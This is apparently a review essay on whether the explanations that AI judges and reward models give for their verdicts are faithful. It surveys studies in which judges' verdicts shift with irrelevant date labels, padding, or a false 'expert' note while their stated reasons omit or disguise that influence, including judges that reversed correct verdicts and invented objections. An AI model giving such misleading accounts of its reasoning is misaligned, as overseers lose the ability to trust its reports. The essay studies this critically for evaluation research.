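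The output format also limits what these studies can show. Their prompt puts the chosen answer before the reason, so a judge that follows this order writes its explanation after its verdict, although both papers describe the explanations as chains of thought. The results are therefore good evidence about after-the-fact justifications but much weaker evidence about judges that reason first. Those judges might be less affected by the labels, or might mention them while working towards a verdict.

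### When silence is innocent

A judge's explanation need not mention a label that did not affect the verdict. For example, a judge that would choose Answer A whatever its date has no reason to discuss dates. *The Silent Judge* describes the ideal as a low shift rate with a high acknowledgement rate. This is a strange combination, because a judge that cites a date it did not use has given an unfaithful explanation. The 2026 paper is more careful and asks for acknowledgement only "when relevant".

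When swapping the date labels changes a judge's choice, the labels may have altered only one of the two verdicts. Suppose a judge would choose A if it saw no labels. It chooses A when A is labelled 2025 and B when B is. The dates altered only the second verdict, so only the second explanation clearly omits something that changed the outcome. Testers need an unlabelled run to identify which verdict the labels altered, and Marioriyad and colleagues report no results without labels.

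This objection lowers the number of unfaithful explanations, but many remain. Claude 3 Haiku's verdict changed on at least 71 story pairs, and in each pair at least one verdict differs from the one it would have given without labels. None of its explanations mentions a date.

A label may influence a judge without changing its verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured this directly by testing typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer and write no text. They used cues such as fake citations, emotional language and claims that most people preferred one answer. For several cues, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict, about as often as the verdict changed. In most of their tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts that were already close.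 Across these tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

If judges that write explanations behave similarly, a label may strengthen or weaken a verdict without deciding it. An explanation that omits the label would be incomplete, but omitting something that changed the verdict is a more serious failure.

The labels are arguably relevant in some cases. An answer from 1950 to a scientific question may be out of date, so a judge could reasonably prefer a newer one. This justifies the verdict but not the explanation, which could have given the date as a reason. The date's relevance may help explain why Gemma and Qwen often mentioned dates for factual answers but hardly ever for stories. Similarly, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judges openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones, whereas information that an answer had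 been refined influenced their verdicts without appearing in their reasons. The ethnicity results do not fit this pattern, however, so whether a cue seems a legitimate reason cannot fully explain whether judges mention it.

### Cue invariance

Tapwal and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call cue invariance. Changing an irrelevant cue should leave both the verdict and the explanation as they were. Writing $C$ for the cue, and keeping $r$ for the ranking, $X$ for the evidence and $e$ for the explanation, they require:

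$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

The first equation applies to the verdicts. In the second, $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording matches a label, and the average of $\phi$ should not depend on the cue.

Tapwal and colleagues propose cue invariance as a practical substitute for faithfulness, but it has some of the same problems as their formal definition. An empty explanation, which satisfies that definition, also satisfies the second equation of cue invariance. A judge that always picks the first answer and always writes "it is clearer" satisfies both equations. A judge that follows the date and says so violates both, even though its explanation is faithful. Cue invariance is a sensible requirement for a fair judge, but a test of honest explanation has to credit a judge for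 admitting an influence. Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, and the judge that admits its bias shows that it is not strictly necessary for faithful ones.

Their experiments asked judges to compare two summaries under five conditions:

| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | Labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program |
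| Flip | The same labels, reversed |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | Reversed labels first, then the true ones |

Most of the experiments used two paraphrases written by the same language model, so even the "true" labels were false for one of them. The summaries hardly differed in quality (two human annotators marked 94 and 92 of 100 pairs as ties), which helps isolate the effect of the labels.

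The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. When the summaries had no labels, a standard judge asked for a direct verdict chose the first one 460 to 550 times, depending on the model. When labels with no bearing on quality attributed the first summary to a language model, three of the five models chose it all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 750 and 860 times.

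The results with reversed labels are harder to interpret. A judge that follows the labels should now choose the second summary more often, but all five models chose the first more often than they did without labels. The main text describes anchoring to the labels in this condition as negligible, while the appendix describes it as strong. The counts suggest that showing labels changed the verdicts, but they don't support the simple explanation that the judge prefers whichever summary carries the language-model label.

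### Ratios and distances

Tapwal and colleagues summarise movement in the verdicts with a measure called label-anchoring in outcomes, or LAO:

$$\text{LAO} = \frac{\text{LDS}}{\text{LDS} + \text{OLS} + \text{TS} + \varepsilon}$$

LDS is the increase, compared with the Blind condition, in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours. OLS is the increase for the other summary, and TS is the increase for ties. For all three measures, a decrease counts as zero. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

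LAO depends almost entirely on the direction of the movement, not its size. If the favoured summary gains one percentage point and nothing else gains, LAO is close to 1. The standard judge never declared a tie in the label experiments, so any gain for one summary was a loss for the other, and LAO could only be about 0 or about 1. The reported score of 1.00 for all five models therefore shows only that each model moved towards the label by some amount.

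The same measure can also hide an improvement. With true labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.00 as a standard judge and about 0.77 under the protocol that fixes evidence before scoring. The underlying movement towards the label was 29 points for the standard judge and 1 point under the protocol, a much larger difference than the fairly close scores suggest. The paper also reports LDS, which is the better measure.

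The measures for explanations have more serious problems. To see how much an explanation changes while the verdict stays the same, Tapwal and colleagues convert both texts into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and compute a distance from the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \cos(e_1, e_2)}{2}$$

The reported average distances are 0.75 to 0.81. Under the formula given, these correspond to cosines between −0.50 and −0.62, which would mean that the vectors for the two explanations point in largely opposite directions. That would be surprising for two short texts defending the same choice between the same summaries. A different formula would explain the numbers better, such as one minus the cosine, which would give cosines of about 0.19 to 0.25. The figures are therefore not reliable evidence that labels make judges rewrite their explanations.

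A second measure scores an explanation 1 if its embedding is closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other label, and 0.5 if neither is closer. The paper names Mistral-7B, which averages about 0.43, as one of the models whose explanations align most with the labels. But random scoring would average 0.5, so more of Mistral's explanations were closer to the opposite label than to the favoured one. The scorer may be generally biased towards one of the descriptions, and the paper includes no human check of what it detects.

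### Fixing the evidence before scoring

In Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference protocol, the judge scores from locked notes. Their most direct test of it was the Reveal-After condition, where the judge first decides with reversed labels and then sees the correct ones. Standard judges revised 76% to 85% of their verdicts after seeing the correct labels, compared with 5% to 22% for judges under the protocol.

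This is a large reduction, but ties account for much of it. With reversed labels, judges using the protocol declared a tie in 823 to 923 of 1,000 comparisons, whereas the standard judges never did. A tie was usually the right verdict, since the humans considered most pairs equal. But the experiment does not show whether the protocol would protect a judge that has to choose between summaries of clearly different quality.

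The standard judges' high revision rate may not show that they followed the labels, either. With reversed labels, Mistral-7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons. The correct labels also favoured the first summary, so following them would have required no revisions. Yet the paper reports that Mistral-7B revised 76% of its verdicts. Unless the two figures come from different sets of summaries, most of those revisions went against the correct label. The judge may have changed its verdicts because it received corrections, whatever they contained.

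The researchers also tested a structured prompt with instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Judges given this prompt still revised 76% to 82% of their verdicts, and with true labels they moved further towards the favoured summary than standard judges did, by 55 to 71 points. Asking judges to reason about these criteria did not stop the label from influencing how they applied them. However, the printed prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so the judges may not have done this reasoning in writing first.

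Explanations can also leave out cues other than labels. In another experiment, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text to test whether judges reward length and then describe it as "detail". The standard judges' verdicts moved 4 to 11 points towards the padded summary, compared with 2 points or less under the evidence-first protocol. It is unclear whether "more detailed" acknowledges the padding. The phrase is related to length, but a reader would take it to mean that the summary contained more information, which it did not. Searching for explicit mentions works well for a date or an author's name but badly for influences like padding.

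The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds, and its models are far smaller than the strongest current judges. Its basic design is still useful, particularly because the Blind condition provides the unlabelled baseline that the studies by Marioriyad and colleagues lack.

### Cue tests on recent judges

The strongest judges have improved since these experiments, at least in resisting labels. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Skywork reward model were highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases it tested. Lukassen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To avoid mistaking a judge's ordinary inconsistency for bias, they sent the original prompts twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed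 with the cue.

For the five language models from 2026, swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Attributing an answer to a famous model, or claiming that most people preferred it, did not produce a clear bias in any of the five. Lukassen and colleagues counted a bias only when the whole confidence interval lay above 5 in 100.

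Changes to the answers themselves still had large effects. Judges reacted to emotional language and invented citations, and all five marked down the better answer when it contained padding. On average across all the tests, the 2026 judges changed 8.6 to 11.3 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, no better than GPT-4o's 8.7. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear and an implausible citation deserves suspicion.

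These judges wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which makes them a better test case than judges that choose first. However, the study's main results measure how often the cue changed verdicts, not how often explanations mentioned it, so they can't be compared with the older acknowledgement rates. Label swaps will also become less informative as judges learn to ignore labels, because an explanation can't acknowledge an influence that didn't occur. Tone and padding still change verdicts, but it is much harder to decide what counts as acknowledging them.

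In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found that recent judges can also acknowledge a cue. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. Each judge assessed every task three times without a cue and three times with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

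In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the records and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the work anyway, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." The verdict is wrong, but the explanation includes the influence that changed it. The judge may have mentioned the expert's opinion because such opinions are normally relevant evidence, unlike the date on a short story.

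Another case comes closer to the silent judges. An agent wrote a text-editing script containing three short macros (stored sequences of keystrokes), and the uncued judge rated the work 100% complete. The cued judge confirmed that the script met every stated criterion, but speculated in its working that the pre-screener had probably objected to two of the macros as trivial. In its final reasoning, which the paper prints in shortened form, the judge lowered the score to 88% on the grounds that the macros did not meet the "spirit" of the task. The task did not require complex macros. The objection looks like the judge's own in the printed reasoning, and only the earlier working connects it to the note.

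Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's run without the note. Opus 4.7 was both a judge and a panel member, so it helped classify its own failures. In 67% of Sonnet's overturned verdicts and 75% of Opus's, the panel concluded that the judge had investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then reversed it to match the note. This category includes cases where the judge openly deferred to the expert and cases where it reinterpreted the evidence without crediting the expert, so the percentages do not measure how often judges acknowledged the note's influence. In one case of reinterpretation, the judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 21 files, then failed the work over placements it called "debatable".

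They also tried a remedy similar to the evidence-first protocol, a checklist that required Sonnet to derive the task's requirements itself and cite a specific observation for each one. The checklist reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned only from 18% to 16%, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the results of Tapwal and colleagues to stronger judges and harder tasks. A single line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share to 5%, but it also reduced how often the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%.

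## Whether the stated reasons fit the verdict and predict the next one

Testers use cue tests to look for influences that an explanation leaves out. They can also check whether the reasons it does give support the verdict, which is fairly easy. A more demanding test is to change the answers being judged and see whether the judge then behaves as those reasons imply.

### Recovering a hidden verdict

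To measure explanation-verdict agreement, a tester removes the verdict, shows someone the explanation alone and asks which answer won. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to twelve judges, from small open-weight models such as Phi-4-mini to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its benchmark contains 2,205 pairs of answers to 243 instructions in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. An annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, each time choosing A, B or a tie and explaining the choice in a few sentences. The judges made the same comparisons and, in the conditions discussed here, wrote each explanation before giving the verdict.

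In the hidden-verdict test, two readers per language tried to infer verdicts from explanations in English, Norwegian and Urdu without seeing the instruction or the answers. They could choose A, B, a tie or "Can't tell". As a control, they read 75 explanations by the human annotators and correctly identified the annotator's choice for 99% of them. They also read 390 explanations by judges. The annotator disagreed with the judge's verdict in about half of these. In those cases, the readers identified the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the annotator's choice 2% of the time. Most of their other answers were "Can't tell".

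The 2% figure adds little, because an explanation that clearly supports B can't also support A. The more useful comparison is with correct verdicts, where the readers recovered the judge's choice from 85% of explanations. The judges' explanations therefore supported their wrong verdicts about as well as their correct ones. In this sample, knowing that the reasons supported the verdict would not have helped to spot the errors.

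Some of the errors may be matters of taste. Only one annotator labelled each comparison, although another person reviewed the label. The judges also declared far fewer ties than the annotators. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all gave the same wrong verdict, they preferred one answer and the annotator saw a tie. A coherent argument for answer B is less worrying if the annotator considered the answers equal than if B was false.

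Asking for explanations did not reliably improve the verdicts either. Mikhailov and colleagues measured agreement with the annotators using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to A, B and ties. Explanations raised the score by 1.4 points when a judge assessed all five criteria at once, but lowered it by 1.5 points when the judge assessed them separately.

The researchers also scored explanations automatically, using a model that estimates how strongly one text implies another. This scoring model picked which of three statements each explanation most strongly implied (A is better, B is better, they are equally good). By this measure, 87% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations supported its verdicts, compared with 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's and 83% of the annotators'. But the scoring model's picks matched the human readers' on only 72% of the judges' explanations. The rate was 95% for Gemini's explanations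 and 54% for Qwen3-32B's, so a judge can score low because the scoring model misclassified its explanations.

### Explanations that give away the verdict

An explanation that consists of "Answer A is better" passes the hidden-verdict test without giving a reason, a problem called leakage. Mikhailov and colleagues checked for it by deleting parts of the explanations and running the automatic reader again. Deleting explicit verdicts such as "Evaluation: B" made almost no difference, because few explanations contained them.

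They then deleted every sentence containing a word such as "better", "preferred" or "equally". The share of explanations that supported their verdicts fell from 71% to 64%. For wrong verdicts, the remaining text still implied the judge's choice 59% of the time and the annotator's 23%. Always guessing the same option would score 33% on this measure, so the explanations contained more than a statement of the verdict.

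This kind of deletion is crude. It removes "better sentence structure", which is a reason, but keeps "Response B is more natural", which partly reveals the result. In one example, Gemini compared two lists of selling points for survey software and preferred Answer B. After the deletion, its explanation still criticised Answer A for confusing the general benefits of online software with unique selling points. A person would infer that B won, but the automatic reader found almost no support for any of the three options and chose A.

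An unfaithful explanation can pass the test even without leakage, so failing is more informative than passing. An explanation that supports the other answer, or neither, is at best an incomplete account of the verdict.

### Reasons that would serve either side

Some reasons fit a verdict and its opposite equally well. Zhao and Daumé give the example of a hotel review that might be truthful or deceptive. GPT-4 cited the review's positive language both when it had to explain why the review was truthful and when it had to explain why it was deceptive. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but neither gives a reason to prefer one label over the other.

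For a question $q$, a prediction $a$, its opposite $\lnot a$ and an explanation $e$, their measure of how much the explanation raises the model's odds is

$$C'(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q,e)}{M(\lnot a \mid q,e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\lnot a \mid q)}$$

where $M$ is the probability that the model assigns. Suppose a judge gives Answer A a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. After reading "Answer A gets the boiling point right", it gives A a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. With natural logarithms, the score is $\log(9/4)$, or about 0.81. If a different explanation lowered the probability to 0.6, the score would be about −0.98, and the explanation would count against the verdict it was meant to justify.

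The 62% to 86% of explanations that failed this measure scored below zero, meaning that the models became less confident in their predictions when their own explanations were added to the prompt. However, zero may be the wrong threshold. Zhao and Daumé had trained the models to classify reviews with an F1 score of 93% to 94%, so many of the initial probabilities were probably close to 1. They then added the explanation in a prompt format that this training had not included. If the unfamiliar format lowered a model's probability from 0.99 to 0.95, the score would be −1.65, even though the model still strongly favoured its original prediction.

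Their training experiment gives another reason to doubt the threshold. They sampled 80 explanations per review and trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring explanations to the lowest-scoring ones. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points. To test whether the new explanations were also more faithful, they trained "student" models on 10 or 20 of the original model's predictions, with explanations. The students then predicted the original model's decisions on new reviews without explanations, which rules out leakage.

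Student models trained on the improved explanations had F1 scores 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than those trained on the ordinary ones. For Mistral on hotel reviews, the student's score rose from 66.2 to 69.8, even though Mistral's improved explanations still averaged below zero on the measure. The measure therefore seems useful for ranking explanations, but a negative score is weak evidence that a particular explanation is unfaithful. These models were classifying reviews, so the experiment does not show how well the method works for judges comparing answers.

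### Removing a stated reason

If a judge says it chose Answer A for its accuracy, a tester can make the answer inaccurate and see whether the verdict changes. Judges sometimes fail even a simpler version of this test that ignores their explanations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the similarly titled paper by Zheng and colleagues) kept the conversation and grading criterion fixed but reversed the evidence in the answer. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Ambiguous criteria and faulty rewrites may account for some of the failures. In the other failures, an explanation that cites the original evidence is hard to believe, because the judge gave the same verdict when that evidence was reversed.

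Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, distinguish two claims that a stated reason might make. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the output. It is sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the output. They measure both as frequencies:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^-}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^-} \mathbb{I}\big[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \neq y\big] \qquad PS(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^+}\sum_{t=1}^{n_f^+} \mathbb{I}\big[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\big]$$

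Here $y$ is the model's original output. The input $x_{-f}$ changes only the factor $f$, while $x_{+f}$ keeps $f$ and removes the other changeable factors. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers submit each edited input three times, and $n_f^-$ and $n_f^+$ are the numbers of valid responses.

Suppose a judge picks Answer A in 100 comparisons and cites its accuracy every time. A tester edits each Answer A to make it inaccurate, then submits every edited pair three times. The verdict changes all three times for 60 pairs, once for 30 pairs and never for 10. The average necessity score is $(60 \times 1 + 30 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 10 \times 0)/100 = 0.70$.

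The tester then restores the accuracy and removes Answer A's other advantages, such as useful tips and a friendly tone. The judge still picks A all three times for 40 pairs, twice for 15 and never for 45. The average sufficiency score is $(40 \times 1 + 15 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 45 \times 0)/100 = 0.50$. Accuracy usually made a difference, but it was enough alone only half the time. If removing the tips gave a necessity score of 0.85, the judge's explanation would also have left out the tips, which influenced its choice more than accuracy did.

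### When two reasons are each enough

When a judge has two good reasons for a verdict and each would be enough alone, both have a necessity score of 0 but a sufficiency score of 1. The two scores together can be read as follows:

| Necessity | Sufficiency | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The reason decides the verdict. |
| High | Low | The reason matters, but only in combination with something else. |
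| Low | High | Another reason would also have been enough, or the judge would pick this answer anyway. |
| Low | Low | The reason has little effect. |

The third row fits both a judge with two good reasons and a judge that always picks the first answer, because either way each reason has a necessity score of 0 and a sufficiency score of 1. To tell the judges apart, the tester has to remove both reasons together. The judge with two good reasons should then stop favouring Answer A, while the other will still pick whichever answer comes first. Pawar and colleagues score factors individually, so their two scores can't separate these cases.

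### How well models rank their own reasons

Pawar and colleagues used two tasks, each with 100 synthetic inputs. In one, a model matched a client with one of 13 financial advisors, using a profile with 18 fields such as age and financial goals. In the other, it scored the risk of a user's request from 1 to 5. Each request contained three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories, including jailbreak attempts and requests for illegal advice. Only the risk task resembles judging, although the models scored requests rather than answers.

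After each decision, the model named the three factors that had influenced it most, in order, from a fixed list. The researchers tested eight models, counting GPT-5.4 at four reasoning settings as four of them. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They compared each model's ranking with the measured scores using Spearman correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The researchers also checked how often an unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest of the three named ones.

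| | Choosing an advisor | Scoring risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Unnamed factor scored higher on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Unnamed factor scored higher on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The rankings are somewhat informative, but not enough for a developer to rely on the top three factors. In the risk task, the models named jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the scores. This happened even though the prompt specified what kind of influence to report, with instructions to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it.

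The averages combine very different results from individual models. In the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. In the advisor task, the share of its responses that left out a factor with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. More reasoning did not consistently improve how GPT-5.4 ranked the factors it named.

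The difference between the tasks is partly due to their design. A request with four risky passages has at most one outside the top three, whereas every client profile has 15 fields outside it. The advisor figures may also be too high, because they compare the weakest of three named factors with the strongest of 15 unnamed ones. Each score comes from only three trials, so some of the 15 will score highly by luck.

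*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap for choices between options with several attributes. It compares the attribute a model said drove its choice with the one a statistical analysis of its behaviour identified. Removing the stated attribute changed the choice in 113 of 314 cases (36%), while removing the attribute inferred from behaviour changed it in 186 (59%). Stated reasons therefore had some effect, but past choices were a better guide to which attribute mattered.

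### Edits that change too much

These tests assume that the tester can change one factor without changing others, which is difficult in ordinary prose. Answer A to the pasta question reads, "Water boils at a lower temperature up there, so the pasta sits in cooler water. Give it a few extra minutes and taste it." Replacing "lower" with "higher" makes the answer inaccurate, but it also makes the answer contradict itself, because water that boils at a higher temperature would not be cooler. If the tester then replaces "cooler" with "hotter", the advice to add a few minutes no longer makes sense. When the verdict flips, the judge may be reacting to the false statement, the contradiction or the poor advice.

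In a control experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Pawar and colleagues replaced a risky passage with a different passage from the same category. If only the category mattered, the risk score should have stayed the same, but it changed about 31% of the time. This rate was nearly identical whether the replaced passage was the factor the models ranked first, second or third. Replacing the top-ranked passage with one from a different category changed the score 71% of the time.

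Some of the 31% may be reasonable, because one jailbreak attempt can be more serious than another. Some may also be ordinary variation between runs, which Lukassen and colleagues subtracted in their cue tests but which the necessity score still includes. A necessity score of 0.3 may therefore be very weak evidence about the factor that the explanation names. A tester needs a comparison edit that rewrites the same passage but preserves the stated reason.

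### Predicting the next verdict

Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a related case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that penguins can't, its explanation has misled the reader about how it answers such questions. Using a new case also reduces leakage, because an explanation that states the original answer does not thereby reveal the answer to the new case.

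They measure precision, the share of predictions that turn out to be right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_{e}(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

$C^*$ is the set of related cases for which the explanation implies an answer, $h_e(x')$ is the answer the reader expects, and $o_{x'}$ is the answer the model gives. A second measure, generality, is higher when these cases are more varied. An explanation can be precise but cover only a narrow range of cases.

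In one task, models acted as judges and picked the response that people preferred from a pair. GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 93.0% when it wrote them before its choice and 91.5% when it wrote them afterwards. On general-knowledge questions, the figures were 81.1% and 83.9%. Writing the explanation first gave no consistent advantage, which is further evidence against the argument from order.

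The 93% is less impressive than it looks. In the judging task, GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and made the predictions from them. More importantly, Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the reader could have predicted the choice without an explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raises this as a general problem with such tests, because people may use what they know about the world instead of the explanation. If one response in the new pair is obviously better, a reader can predict the verdict without an explanation.

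People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), although different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. Training a judge to write explanations that people like may therefore do nothing to make its verdicts more predictable.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Newer studies measure the reader's accuracy without the explanation first. In the procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes, the reader sees the original case, the model's answer and the changed case, and makes a prediction. The reader then predicts again with the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

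$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove 5 of the 20 points of error, so the NSG is 0.25.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of related cases. Most cases called for a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease. To avoid artificial edits, they mostly paired existing records that differed in one or two features. Five language models acted as readers, at least three of which were also among the 18 tested. For every model tested, explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%.

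A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answer. This is some of the best evidence for self-explanations. A sensible general argument for an answer could help a reader predict almost any competent model, but these explanations also contained information about the particular model that wrote them.

The size of the gain depends on the reader and on the new cases. Using general-knowledge questions, Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. A weaker reading model gained about 30 percentage points and a stronger one about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without help. The kind of new case that produced the largest gain also differed between the two readers. To find out whether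 a judge's explanations are useful, a developer should therefore test them with the people or models that will read them.

These newer results come from predictions about people, moral choices and factual questions, not from comparisons of two answers. They make it more likely that judges' explanations contain useful information, but the gains for judges could be quite different. A judge's reasons often refer to broad qualities such as clarity, and its verdict on a new pair may be harder to predict from those.

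Explanations that help on average can mislead in particular cases. For the models whose results Mayne and colleagues list, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle fits the first decision, so a reader who saw only that decision would have no reason to doubt it.

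## Explaining reward models that output only a score

When a judge writes out its reasons, testers can check them. A score-only reward model returns just a number, such as 2.1 for one answer and 1.0 for another, so researchers have to infer an explanation from its behaviour or internal activations. Like a judge's written reasons, the inferred explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its score.

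### Rewriting an answer one attribute at a time

Contrastive explanation uses edits like those that test a judge's stated reasons. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, adapted it to reward models:

1. Take the preferred and the rejected answer, and one of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or verbosity.
2. Have GPT-4o find the words in each answer that relate to the attribute.
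3. Have it rewrite the preferred answer to be worse on that attribute, or the rejected answer to be better, concentrating on those words.
4. Score the rewritten answer and compare it with the other original answer.

A rewritten answer is a counterfactual if it flips the reward model's preference and a semifactual if it doesn't. Suppose a reward model gives Answer A about pasta a score of 2.1 and Answer B a score of 1.0. Removing A's cooking tip lowers its score to 1.6, which is still above B's, so this rewrite is a semifactual. Giving A the wrong boiling point lowers its score to 0.4, which is below B's, so this rewrite is a counterfactual. The correct boiling point was therefore worth 1.7 points and the tip 0.5, amounts that can't be calculated from the preferences alone.

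The method can distinguish between models that prefer the same answer. Two of the reward models that Jiang and colleagues tested had the same architecture but different training data. Both preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to identify its owner. The first model's preference flipped when GPT-4o made the preferred answer less assertive or less relevant, among other changes. The second model's preference flipped only for the rewrites on sensitivity and informativeness, so it seemed to depend more on privacy. Of the three models tested, only the second had training data that included the harmlessness dataset this comparison came from, so the explanations reflected a known difference between the models.

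A single flip is weak evidence, however. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o make 15 random rewrites of each answer without specifying an attribute. At least one random rewrite of the preferred answer flipped the preference in 64% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. For the 15 attribute rewrites, the range was 76% to 83%. If a reward model lowers its score after almost any change to a good answer, it will seem sensitive to whichever attribute the tester names. Here too the tester needs control edits, in this case rewrites that don't change the attribute.

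### Turning preferences into principles

A developer may want to know what a reward model prefers in general. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compresses a set of preferences into a short list of written principles, called a constitution. A language model reads each pair of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the whole dataset, and the algorithm keeps the principles with the most correct choices minus incorrect ones.

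Researchers test the constitution by having a language model use it to judge new pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues reversed the labels on human preference data, so that the answers people had rejected were marked as preferred. They used 324 pairs to write the constitution and 324 to test it. The judge agreed with 61% of the reversed labels when it had the constitution and 34% when it didn't. With the original labels, the constitution did not clearly improve agreement, because the judge already agreed with most of them. High agreement with ordinary preferences may therefore come from the judge's own preferences and be weak evidence about the principles.

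*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a long list of numbers as a few active features out of many. The researchers convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, subtract one from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. Each pair has about four active features out of 32. GPT-5 names each feature after reading five pairs in which that feature is strong. A second model labels new pairs using only the name, and the researchers discard names whose labels do not correlate with the feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

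They measured fit with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across seven datasets, the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they recovered about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over chance. The features also matched 60.4% of the explanations that annotators had written, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. The method might therefore miss the boiling point in the pasta example.

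Both studies mainly summarise human choices, so they show what a reward model could learn from the data, which may differ from what it does learn. To describe the model itself, a developer would run the same procedure on the model's verdicts.

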